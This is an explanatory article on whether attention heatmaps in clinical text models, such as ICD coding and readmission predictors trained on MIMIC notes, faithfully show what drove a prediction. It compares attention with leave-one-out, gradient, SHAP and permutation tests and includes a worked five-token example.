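# Attention heatmaps in clinical text models: how to check whether the highlighted words matter to the prediction

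## What an attention heatmap is and what it is taken to show

An attention heatmap is a copy of a text in which colour shows how much weight a machine-learning model gave each word. In medicine, the text is usually a clinical note, and the model predicts something about the patient, such as a diagnosis or the chance of a return to hospital. The model computes a weighted average over all the positions in the note, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. They are never negative and add up to 1. Software shades words with larger weights darker, so the note looks as if someone had highlighted it.

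Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) give a typical example of a highlighted note in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. A 63-year-old woman with asthma, coronary disease and diabetes arrives from another hospital in septic shock, and her doctors find endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. The model outputs 421.0, the code for acute and subacute bacterial endocarditis, and colour marks part of the note as the explanation. A hospital coder who must accept or reject the code can go straight to the coloured words instead of searching through what might be thousands. The coder may also conclude, though nobody has yet checked, that the model chose 421.0 because of those words.

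### From a note to a set of weights

The software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or, in newer models, pieces of words. *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) reports that the average note in the standard research dataset has about 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens after splitting. Each token is first represented by a fixed vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. An encoder, the main body of the network, turns these vectors into hidden states, one per position. Each hidden state includes information from the surrounding text, so "pain" after "denies" can have a different hidden state from "pain" after "severe".

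A classifier needs one vector for the whole note, and attention supplies it. In the plain form that Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, use, the network computes a score eᵢ from the hidden state hᵢ at each position i. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The network then averages the hidden states with these weights and hands the result to the classifier:

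v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

p = σ(β · v + b)

Here β is a vector of learned classifier weights, b is an offset that some models leave out, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the predicted probability. Training adjusts all the learned numbers together to make p more accurate. It does not ordinarily reward attention weights that a doctor would find sensible.

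Model builders add attention layers to improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text word by word while keeping a running memory, to predict death within a year. Adding attention raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Logistic regression on plain word counts scored nearly as high, at 0.82. The heatmap is a by-product of attention, since the model already computes the weights and drawing them takes little extra work.

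Drawing a heatmap requires choices about scale and graphic style. If a model spread its attention evenly over 2,000 tokens, each would get 0.0005, so a display has to rescale the weights or colour only those above a cut-off. To compare graphic styles, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts classify 200 research articles each, with the attention weights drawn as background shading, as text brightness or as a bar under each word. The experts rated the highlights low for helpfulness, with averages peaking around 3 on a five-point scale. For systematic reviews, shading averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75, although the same model supplied the weights. The texts were research abstracts and the raters few, but it seems that how helpful a heatmap feels depends partly on its design.

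### The records and the prediction tasks

Much of the research on clinical text uses MIMIC, a family of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The third version, described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016), covers 38,597 adults in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. It holds notes, laboratory results, billing codes and dates of death, all without patients' names. A newer release, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients of the same hospital. A discharge summary is the long narrative that doctors write at the end of a stay, covering the reason for admission, the treatment and the instructions for care afterwards. Findings on MIMIC therefore depend on how staff at one hospital write notes.

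The most studied task is medical coding. Every hospital stay needs codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and in many countries these codes determine how much the hospital gets paid. The ninth edition has about 17,000 codes, and the American version of the tenth has about 140,000. A model has to pick the ones that apply, about 16 for an average MIMIC-III summary. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) adds that coding staff and regulators both want to see the text behind a code, which is a large part of why highlights appeal here.

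Other tasks involve forecasting. In Jain and colleagues' readmission task, the model gets every note up to the point when the patient leaves intensive care and predicts whether the patient will return within 30 days. In their mortality task, it gets all notes from the stay except the discharge summary and predicts death within one year. They also tested phenotyping, in which the model recognises which of 25 common acute conditions, such as pneumonia and septicaemia, a patient has. The inputs for these tasks average nearly 4,000 tokens. The difference between forecasting and coding matters for heatmaps because a coder can often point to words in the discharge summary that state the diagnosis and so justify the code, but no phrase in a note states that the patient will return within 30 days.

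### A separate heatmap for every code

A coding model with one set of attention weights would have to use the same average of the note for endocarditis and for a broken hip. Label-wise attention gives each code its own weights over the note. Metzner, Gao and colleagues, in *Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Text Classification*, say coding models use it extensively. For each code ℓ, the network compares a learned vector uₗ with every hidden state to get the scores, then applies softmax, averages and classifies as before.

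Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) introduced CAML, the model that set the pattern, in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. Its encoder is a convolution, a filter that slides along the text and combines a short run of neighbouring words at each step, ten in the tuned version. In *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020) objected that a fixed window works poorly when the evidence is in two places. In their example, the code for a personal history of prostate cancer depends on both "past medical history" and "prostate cancer", which appears much later in the note. Their model, LAAT, runs an LSTM over the note in both directions, so every hidden state can draw on the entire text.

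PLM-ICD, from Huang and colleagues, keeps LAAT's attention layer but uses an existing transformer, pretrained on biomedical and clinical text, as the encoder. Such transformers typically accept at most 512 tokens, so PLM-ICD splits the note into segments, encodes each one separately and concatenates the hidden states. A word in one segment cannot affect the hidden states in another, so the label-wise attention layer is the first to combine information from the whole note.

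| Model | Encoder | Score of position i for code ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| CAML (2018) | convolution over ten-word windows | uₗ · hᵢ |
| LAAT (2020) | LSTM in both directions | uₗ · tanh(W hᵢ) |
| PLM-ICD (2022) | pretrained transformer, segment by segment | uₗ · tanh(W hᵢ) |

W is another matrix of learned numbers, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested all three models in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* and point out that the models share one framework. Edin and colleagues had trouble with numerical overflow in PLM-ICD's label-wise layer, so they replaced that layer with standard cross-attention, which trained more stably and still yields a row of weights for each code.

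MIMIC-III has nearly 9,000 different codes, and for each discharge summary a model of this kind computes a separate set of weights over the same tokens for each code. The screen shows the set for the code the user clicks.

### Transformers have no single heatmap

A transformer such as the one inside PLM-ICD uses attention throughout, and the weights there do a different job. They build new hidden states out of old ones. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and within a head every position gets its own set of weights over all the positions. *A Weakly Supervised Transformer for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Subphenotyping from EHRs* (2025) gives the usual formula. The network turns each position k into a query vector qₖ and each position j into a key vector kⱼ, and computes

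αₖⱼ = softmax over j of (qₖ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors in that head. The result is a square table, with one row of weights for each token. The weight αₖⱼ governs how much of position j goes into the new vector at position k in that head, which is still many steps away from the prediction.

*ClinicalBERT* (2019), a transformer for predicting readmission, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 such tables. For an input of 512 tokens, they contain about 38 million weights. A heatmap shows only one value per token, so whoever makes it must choose a layer, a head (or an average of heads) and a row. There is no agreed way to choose. The ClinicalBERT figure shows a single head. Carvallo and colleagues averaged over the heads of the final layer. *EHR2Path* (2025), which forecasts what happens next to a patient from structured records, has eight special summary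 tokens, and its heatmaps show every stretch of input that is among the five most attended for at least one of them. Each choice is defensible, but two of them can highlight different words for the same prediction.

Even for PLM-ICD, whose label-wise layer offers one natural row of weights per code, a heatmap of that row doesn't show how the attention heads inside the encoder have already moved information between positions. With large language models that generate text, the choice of which weights to show comes up again for every token they produce.

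### Heatmaps as explanations in clinical papers

The claim that attention explains predictions appeared with the models themselves. Mullenbach and colleagues state that CAML's attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". As evidence, they had a physician rate snippets for 100 predicted codes without knowing which method had picked them. The physician rated CAML's snippet informative for 46 codes and highly informative for 22. A simpler method's snippet was rated informative for 48 and highly informative for 20. That method picked the four words in the note most similar to the official description of the code, and used no prediction model. The comparison gave it some advantage by leaving out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found no match. Still, a physician's approval cannot show that the highlighted words drove CAML's prediction, because text matching with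 no access to CAML received similar ratings.

*ClinicalBERT* draws a similar inference with less support. Its figure shows one head's attention weights for a sentence about a man with heart failure and sepsis, with high weights on "acute" and "chronic". According to the caption, this reveals which terms predict readmission. The reason given is that "chronic" intuitively suggests readmission. That may well be true of patients, but it does not establish what the model's output depended on.

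Some attention highlights appear in tools built for working coders. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, used records from National Taiwan University Hospital to build a web service. When a trainee clicks on a code, the service highlights words whose attention weight exceeds a threshold as the key words that support it. In a trial with eight coders at another hospital, the median F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed codes against wrong ones, rose from 0.832 to 0.922. However, the trial gave coders the list of predicted codes, so the gain is not evidence that the highlights help. The set-up that produces the highlights also uses the official definition of the code as well as the diagnosis text, whereas the one that predicts the codes uses only the diagnosis text, so the highlights may not describe the computation that produced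 the suggested code.

Li and colleagues list further coding papers that display attention, including one whose heatmaps are meant to help coders follow the system's "inference logic". Edin and colleagues found that most studies of explainable coding used attention weights as the explanation and did not compare them with anything else. Meanwhile, researchers outside medicine were publicly debating the practice. *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, drew the reply *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) within the year.

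### Three claims that one picture can carry

When someone points at a dark word in a heatmap, they may mean any of several things.

People may take a highlight to mean that the word's position got a large weight in the average. This is true by construction if the software plotted the correct weights. Strictly, the weight applies to the hidden state at that position, which also contains information from other words.

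They may mean that the prediction would have been different without the word. This is a claim about cause and effect inside the model, and it has to be tested by experiment because a large attention weight is not enough to establish it.

Or they may mean that the word is good clinical evidence for the diagnosis. That is a medical judgement about the note and does not depend on the model. In the case of the woman with septic shock, the word "endocarditis" supports code 421.0 even if the model arrived at that code largely from the mention of bacteria in her blood. A heatmap with "endocarditis" in dark red would then mark sound clinical evidence but poorly describe how the model made its prediction.

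Researchers describe this difference with the terms faithfulness and plausibility, usually citing Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The claim that a word changed the output is about faithfulness. The claim about clinical evidence is close to plausibility but not the same, since a tired reader can find weak evidence convincing. Researchers often measure plausibility by the overlap between the highlights and words that an expert marked.

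Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it is faithful to the model. Anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and a reader who does not know can only report whether the highlights seem reasonable. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would perform better with these heatmaps because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but none of the heatmaps would show how the model reached its answer. A user study can therefore show that highlights are useful without showing that they are faithful.

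They worry most about explanations that are convincing but wrong about the model. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the real basis of the prediction. A clinician with a heatmap is in much the same position. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They think it is more practical to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

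### A five-token example

A toy model illustrates the distinctions, using invented numbers small enough to check by hand. It predicts whether a patient has diabetes from a note of five tokens: "denies", "pain", "takes", "metformin" and a full stop. Metformin is a common diabetes drug.

The classifier only multiplies and adds before it applies the sigmoid. It therefore makes no difference whether it scores the averaged vector or scores each hidden state first and averages afterwards:

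β · v = Σᵢ αᵢ (β · hᵢ)

Each token has its own score, β · hᵢ, which is what the classifier would compute if all the attention were on that position. A positive score counts towards diabetes and a negative score counts against it. The offset b is zero.

| Token | Attention weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| denies | 0.05 | −1 |
| pain | 0.10 | −1 |
| takes | 0.15 | 2 |
| metformin | 0.30 | 4 |
| . | 0.40 | 2.25 |

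The weighted sum is (0.05 × −1) + (0.10 × −1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.40 × 2.25) = 2.25. The sigmoid of 2.25 is 0.905, so the model gives the patient a 90.5% probability of diabetes.

The full stop can score 2.25 because the score belongs to the hidden state at that position, and the encoder has mixed the preceding words into that state. CAML and LAAT would not score a full stop, because their preprocessing discards any token without a letter in it. The toy example represents models that keep punctuation, and transformers, which add their own start and end markers.

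The heatmap of this note is darkest on the full stop, with "metformin" second. This means only that the full stop got the most weight in the average. The full stop is worthless as clinical evidence, and a doctor would point to "metformin" instead. The colours do not show whether the full stop changed the 0.905, or by how much.

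## Comparing attention with other measures of word importance

To check whether the full stop in the five-token note contributed to the 90.5%, one can measure each word's effect on the output another way and see whether the attention weights rank the words in the same order. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) made this comparison on movie reviews, news, tweets, question answering and two sets of MIMIC discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if high attention marks the words responsible for a prediction, those words should also rank high on measures taken from the output. Most later work either follows their procedure or disputes it.

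### Leave-one-out scores

To get a leave-one-out score, the researcher removes one word, runs the model again on the shortened note and records how far the output moves:

LOOᵢ = | p(note without word i) − p(whole note) |

Every word needs its own run, so a note of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 of them.

In the toy model, removing a token also removes its attention weight, so the remaining weights must be rescaled to sum to 1. Removing "metformin" lowers the weighted sum from 2.25 to 1.05 and leaves weights that total 0.70, so rescaling gives 1.05 / 0.70 = 1.5. The sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.818, which is 0.087 below the original 0.905. The toy model keeps the other hidden states unchanged, but a real encoder would recompute them from the shortened note.

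| Token removed | Its attention weight | New weighted sum | New probability | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| denies | 0.05 | 2.42 | 0.918 | 0.014 |
| pain | 0.10 | 2.61 | 0.932 | 0.027 |
| takes | 0.15 | 2.29 | 0.908 | 0.004 |
| metformin | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.818 | 0.087 |
| . | 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.905 | 0 |

The full stop has the most attention and no effect at all. A little algebra shows why. If S is the weighted sum for the whole note and sᵢ is the token's own score, removing the token shifts the sum by

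αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (S − sᵢ)

A token's attention weight affects the output by multiplying the gap between the token's score and the average. The full stop scores 2.25, exactly the average, so removing it doesn't change the average. Removing "pain" changes the output more, even though it has a quarter of the full stop's weight, because its score is far from the average.

The size of the change also doesn't show its direction. Removing "metformin" lowers the probability of diabetes, while removing any of the three words before it raises it. Removing "takes" raises the probability even though the word has a positive score, because that score is slightly below the average.

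### Gradient scores

A gradient score measures how fast the output changes when a word's input vector changes slightly. Software can compute it for all the words in a single backward pass through the network, which makes it far cheaper than leaving words out one at a time. Jain and Wallace's version multiplies the gradient by the word's own input vector xᵢ and ignores the sign:

gᵢ = | xᵢ · ∂p/∂xᵢ |

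Jain and Wallace kept the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradient scores. A word can affect the output by changing the hidden states or by shifting attention towards or away from some position, and the gradient scores include only the first effect. Leave-one-out scores include both, because the model recomputes everything after a word is removed. Jain and Wallace got similar results with these scores.

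### Kendall's tau

Each word now has an attention weight and a second score, and Kendall's tau measures how similarly the two order the words. It looks at every pair of words and asks whether both scores put the same word of the pair on top. With n words, C pairs in agreement, D pairs in disagreement and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

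Attention ranks the five tokens in the toy note, from highest to lowest, as full stop, "metformin", "takes", "pain", "denies". The leave-one-out scores rank them as "metformin", "pain", "denies", "takes", full stop. The two orders agree on four of the ten pairs, since both place "metformin" above "takes", "pain" and "denies", and "pain" above "denies". They disagree on the other six, four of which involve the full stop. Tau is therefore (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. A random order would have an average tau of 0, so for this note the heatmap matches the leave-one-out order slightly less well than chance.

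Without ties, the share of word pairs that two scores order the same way is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau. A tau of 0.4 therefore means that the scores agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% on average for random ordering.

### Integrated gradients and SHAP

Later studies mostly use more elaborate reference scores. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input with no content, often a row of padding tokens, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up the gradients on the way:

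IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂p/∂xᵢ at x′ + a(x − x′) da

Here x′ is the baseline and a runs from 0 to 1. The word scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real text and the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects every score.

SHAP scores come from game theory. If the words of a note are added one by one, the SHAP score of word i is how much the output changes when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders. Calculating this exactly requires the output for every subset of the words, which is impossible for anything longer than a short sentence, so software approximates it. LIME, a related method, hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

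Leave-one-out and SHAP scores can disagree even when both are computed correctly. Suppose a discharge summary mentions diabetes twice, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 if it sees at least one mention and 0.1 if it sees none. Removing either mention changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero. SHAP gives each mention 0.4, because it averages over the orders in which the mentions can be added. The first one added raises the output by 0.8, and each mention is first in half of the orders. The scores differ because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single mention, while SHAP divides the total increase of 0.8 between the two.

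### Results on clinical notes

Jain and Wallace used two MIMIC tasks. In one, the model predicts whether a discharge summary has the code for diabetes. In the other, it classifies each patient's anaemia as acute or chronic. Jain and colleagues then ran the gradient comparison on readmission, mortality and phenotyping. They added two tasks from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which the model predicts which hip or knee surgery patients will return within 30 days because of complications.

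Both papers compared two encoders. One is an LSTM that reads the note in both directions. The other, included for contrast, computes each hidden state from a single word, and the attention layer then averages these states. The table gives the mean tau between attention and gradient scores. Ranges cover the two classes of note.

| Task | LSTM | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
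| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Phenotyping | 0.24 | 0.89 |

For the LSTM, leave-one-out scores gave almost the same results on the two tasks where Jain and Wallace reported them: 0.38 to 0.44 for diabetes and 0.42 to 0.44 for anaemia.

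The averaging encoder has much higher values on every task, and part of the reason is built into the arithmetic. When each hidden state depends on one word only and the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient for word i is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × αᵢ × (β · ∂hᵢ/∂xᵢ)

With a simple encoder, a word's attention weight is one factor in its gradient, so words with more attention tend to get larger gradient scores. In an LSTM, changing one word can alter the hidden states at every position, so the word's gradient is a sum over all positions, and its own attention weight contributes only one of the terms. Jain and Wallace expected attention to agree better with gradients in the simple encoder, and suspected that the LSTM's mixing of words weakened the agreement.

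None of these models used label-wise attention. Each had one set of attention weights per note, so the numbers probably don't apply directly to CAML or PLM-ICD.

The few comparisons on non-text data also count against attention. On Korean health survey data, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, deliberately included fasting blood glucose as an input to a diabetes model, but glucose was not among the six variables with the most attention in any of their four designs. On gene-expression data, Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, found that attention rankings correlated negatively with SHAP (−0.22), though the classifier did no better than chance.

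### Why a weak correlation can be significant in every note

In both papers, the share of clinical notes with a statistically significant correlation rounds to 1.00. This is weak support for heatmaps, because significance only indicates that the two word rankings are related, and in a long note even a weak correlation can be significant.

If two orders of n words were unrelated, tau would still vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of

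√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

Tau must be about twice this to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is about 0.33 for a 19-word sentence, the average length in Jain and Wallace's short movie reviews. It falls to about 0.03 for the average diabetes summary, which has 1,858 tokens, and to about 0.02 for the average note in the mortality task, which has 3,901.

The short movie reviews had a mean tau of 0.38 to 0.40, about the same as the diabetes notes, but the correlation was significant in fewer than 60% of the reviews. Attention matched the gradients no better in the clinical notes. The notes had enough words for a modest correlation to be statistically significant, and Jain and Wallace also attribute the consistent significance to length.

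### Most words in a note are irrelevant

A more serious problem is that tau weights every pair of words equally. Most of the words in a discharge summary have next to no effect on any one prediction, and a heatmap leaves them uncoloured. It doesn't matter which of two such words ranks 1,400th and which 1,500th, but nearly all the pairs that tau compares are of this kind.

When few tokens in a note matter, tau mostly reflects how attention and gradients order the irrelevant ones. Suppose a note has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 matter, and both scores put those 20 at the top in the same order but arrange the other 1,980 at random. The two heatmaps would colour the same tokens, yet tau would be about 0.02, because 98% of the pairs consist of two irrelevant tokens. If the scores instead ordered the 1,980 identically, but one put the important 20 at the top and the other put them at the bottom, the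 heatmaps would have no coloured tokens in common and tau would be 0.96.

So we can learn little from a tau of 0.4 over a whole note about the words that a clinician would see highlighted. The diabetes results may illustrate this. Jain and Wallace observed that a few words identify the positive notes, and that attention agrees better with the other measures in such cases. But the mean tau between attention and gradients is lower for the positive notes (0.38) than for the negative ones (0.47).

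They acknowledged that irrelevant words could be adding noise that lowers tau, but gave two reasons to doubt that this fully explains the low values. First, noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either measure. Second, attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder, even though the irrelevant words were still there.

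The second reason is weaker than it looks. In the averaging encoder, the attention weight multiplies the effect of every word, so both scores tend to rank even the irrelevant words in a similar order. The first reason is better because it shows that two measures taken from the output rank words in a shared order that attention only partly matches. But it doesn't show where in the ranking attention is wrong, which is what matters for a heatmap.

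In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson's correlation instead of Kendall's tau, which they considered misleading because of the noise at the bottom of the ranking. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, so it depends more on the few large ones. For ordinary LSTMs on the same two MIMIC tasks, attention correlated with gradients at 0.63 for anaemia and 0.65 for diabetes, and with integrated gradients at 0.43 and 0.55. The two statistics have different scales, so the fact that these values are higher than the taus doesn't indicate better agreement. Mohankumar and colleagues also measured the distance between the whole attention and importance distributions, and found the worst agreement on the two clinical tasks, out of eight text classification datasets.

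Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, also argue for Pearson over rank correlation. They add that agreement between methods is very low on texts that are easy for a model to learn. If that holds for clinical notes, the test may show the least agreement on some of the cases that the model handles easily.

### Comparing only the top words

An obvious fix is to compare only the top k words, which are the ones a heatmap colours. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees well with other scores on those words. But they noted that someone has to choose k, and that the two lists may contain different words, which rules out an ordinary correlation.

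The choice of k strongly affects how much two methods appear to agree. As k approaches the length of the text, any two lists must overlap more, until at full length they contain the same words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) proposes choosing k separately for each text and method, based on how the scores are distributed, and reports that this removes some of the apparent disagreement. Agreement improves most for integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input.

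Single tokens may also be too small a unit for comparing methods. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) gives the example of a 13-token sentence in which no two methods choose the same top four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens are in at least one method's top four. Its hypothesis is that methods often pick different words from the same phrase. If one method marked "acute" and another marked "endocarditis" in "acute endocarditis", a token-level comparison would count this as a disagreement, but a hospital coder would see two highlights on the same diagnosis.

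*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies five methods to a transformer that sorts medical abstracts and finds little overlap among their top tokens. It measures overlap by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. SHAP and LIME, which both perturb the input, overlap at 0.31. Two gradient-based methods, one of which multiplies gradients by attention weights, overlap at 0.30. The lowest figure, 0.19, is for SHAP and the method that uses attention, which would mean about three shared words on lists of ten. Because that method also uses gradients, this isn't a result about raw attention weights. Low overlap isn't limited to attention either, since SHAP and LIME share fewer than half their top tokens.

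### The reference scores disagree with one another

If SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients don't agree with each other, it's unclear why attention should agree with them, which raises doubts about the whole procedure.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested this on five datasets of ordinary, non-clinical English. They computed LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a network's internal activations with those for a reference input) and two versions of SHAP for two models, an LSTM of the kind Jain and Wallace used and DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout, which follows the weights from layer to layer, to turn the attention tables into one weight per token. Their averages below exclude comparisons between a SHAP version and the method it builds on.

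| Mean Kendall's tau | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with reference scores | 0.18 | 0.17 |

For the LSTM, attention agreed with the reference scores less than those scores agreed with one another, much as Jain and Wallace claimed. The gap was wider when the model classified a single text, which is closest to the clinical tasks. On long movie reviews, the reference scores correlated with one another at 0.56 or more, but with attention at only 0.20 to 0.25. Jain and Wallace's argument doesn't hold for the transformer, where attention agreed with the reference scores slightly better than those scores agreed with one another. A low tau there isn't evidence against attention in particular. Even the two versions of SHAP, which are meant to approximate the same quantity, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18 on DistilBERT.

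The 2019 results are fair evidence that attention in LSTMs ranks words differently from gradients and leave-one-out scores, which roughly agree with each other. But the results give no reason to expect that the same test would be informative for PLM-ICD, which uses a transformer encoder.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended the work and recommended dropping rank correlation as a test of attention. In one of their examples, a movie-review sentence, the methods' heatmaps look much alike and nearly all highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. They report similar results with Pearson's correlation, so changing the statistic may not fix the problem on transformers. More fundamentally, they object that the test assumes a single ideal ranking for every method to recover, when several rankings might each capture part of what the model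 does.

Their 2021 paper recommended diagnostic tests of the methods to practitioners. Their 2022 paper instead suggested trying several methods and asking people whether the highlights match their intuition, possibly alongside such tests. However, asking people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only when both use the same baseline, remove information in the same way and explain the same output. A plain gradient and a SHAP score are different quantities, so they need not match. The paper recommends checking the set-up before drawing any conclusion, starting with whether both methods explain the same number and score the same units of text. For a clinical coding model, this would mean checking that both scores refer to the same code and that neither method splits words that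 the other keeps whole.

### Equally good scores can disagree

Jain and Wallace based their argument on attention agreeing poorly with several measures at once. They did not claim that gradients or leave-one-out scores were ground truth, and they conceded that how strong a correlation should be is subjective.

A single disagreement between two measures of word importance proves little, because both can identify words that affect the prediction. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a transformer that judges whether clinical studies are methodologically rigorous. Both methods scored all 80,901 tokens in 200 abstracts, chosen to over-represent difficult cases. Their scores correlated weakly (tau 0.19, Pearson 0.37). But when the researchers masked tokens in the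 order each method gave, the predicted probability changed by nearly the same average amount, 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients. SHAP was better at finding words that counted against rigour, and integrated gradients at finding words that counted for it.

Zhou and colleagues also point out a bias in their reference score. The padding baseline for integrated gradients should ideally be neutral, but the model gave it an 11.7% probability of being a rigorous study, while 41.5% of the sampled studies were rigorous. This low baseline may inflate the scores of words that favour a positive answer.

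They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to explain the classifier's predictions. It chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's outputs, and then assigned an importance score to every token. Its scores had taus of only 0.02 to 0.04 with SHAP and integrated gradients, though even these correlations were statistically significant because the calculation pooled more than 80,000 tokens. Masking tokens in GPT-4o's order moved the probability by less than 0.03, which showed that its explanation was poor, though newer models might do better. The weak agreement could not have shown this on its own, because SHAP and integrated gradients also agreed only weakly with each other and both passed the masking test.

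## Changing the attention weights while the note stays the same

A more direct test is to change the attention weights and see whether the prediction changes. The words in the note and the hidden states the encoder computed from them stay the same. Only the weight of each hidden state in the average changes. If a heatmap shows why the model made its prediction, very different weights on the same note should lead to a different prediction.

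In the five-token note, suppose someone swaps the weights of "metformin" and the full stop, so that "metformin" gets 0.40 and the full stop 0.30. The heatmap is now darkest on the drug name, which a doctor would find much more sensible. But the weighted sum rises only from 2.25 to 2.425, and the probability of diabetes from 0.905 to 0.919. If sᵢ is the score of token i, swapping the weights of tokens i and j shifts the weighted sum by

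(αᵢ − αⱼ) × (sⱼ − sᵢ)

which here is 0.10 × 1.75 = 0.175. The shift is small if the two weights are close. It is also small if the two scores are close, however different the weights may be.

### Measuring the change in output and the change in heatmap

These tests need one number for how far the output moved and another for how far the weights moved. For the output, most researchers use total variation distance (TVD). It adds up the change in probability over all the classes c and halves the total:

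TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_c | p_c − q_c |

With two classes, such as diabetes and no diabetes, the TVD is the change in the predicted probability, so it is 0.014 for the swap above.

For the weights, the usual measure is Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m), where m = (α + α′)/2 and KL(a ‖ b) = Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

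JSD ranges from 0 for identical heatmaps to ln 2 (about 0.69) for heatmaps that put their weight on entirely different words. This maximum is the same for a text of any length. The swap in the toy note has a JSD of only 0.007 because the two weights it exchanges were already similar.

### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace began with random permutation. They ran the encoder once, kept its hidden states, randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions and recomputed the output. They repeated the shuffle and recomputation 100 times for each text and recorded the median TVD. They plotted this median against the largest weight in the original heatmap, because a heatmap with one very dark word most strongly implies that a particular word mattered.

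The attention weights in the toy note can be arranged in only 120 orders, so all of them can be tested. Shuffling the weights changes the probability by a median of 0.14, which is large. But the lowest probability is 0.506, so the model would predict diabetes under every shuffle. Whether the weights matter here depends on whether one cares about the probability or the yes-or-no decision.

Trained LSTMs were often less sensitive than this. In one negative movie review, the original heatmap was darkest on "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many texts across their datasets where the largest weight was high but shuffling made little difference. Mohankumar and colleagues attribute this to hidden states so similar that nearly any average of them is the same.

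In the diabetes task, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace call this the exception rather than the rule. They suspect it happens because a few words identify positive notes, and the probability drops once those words lose their weight.

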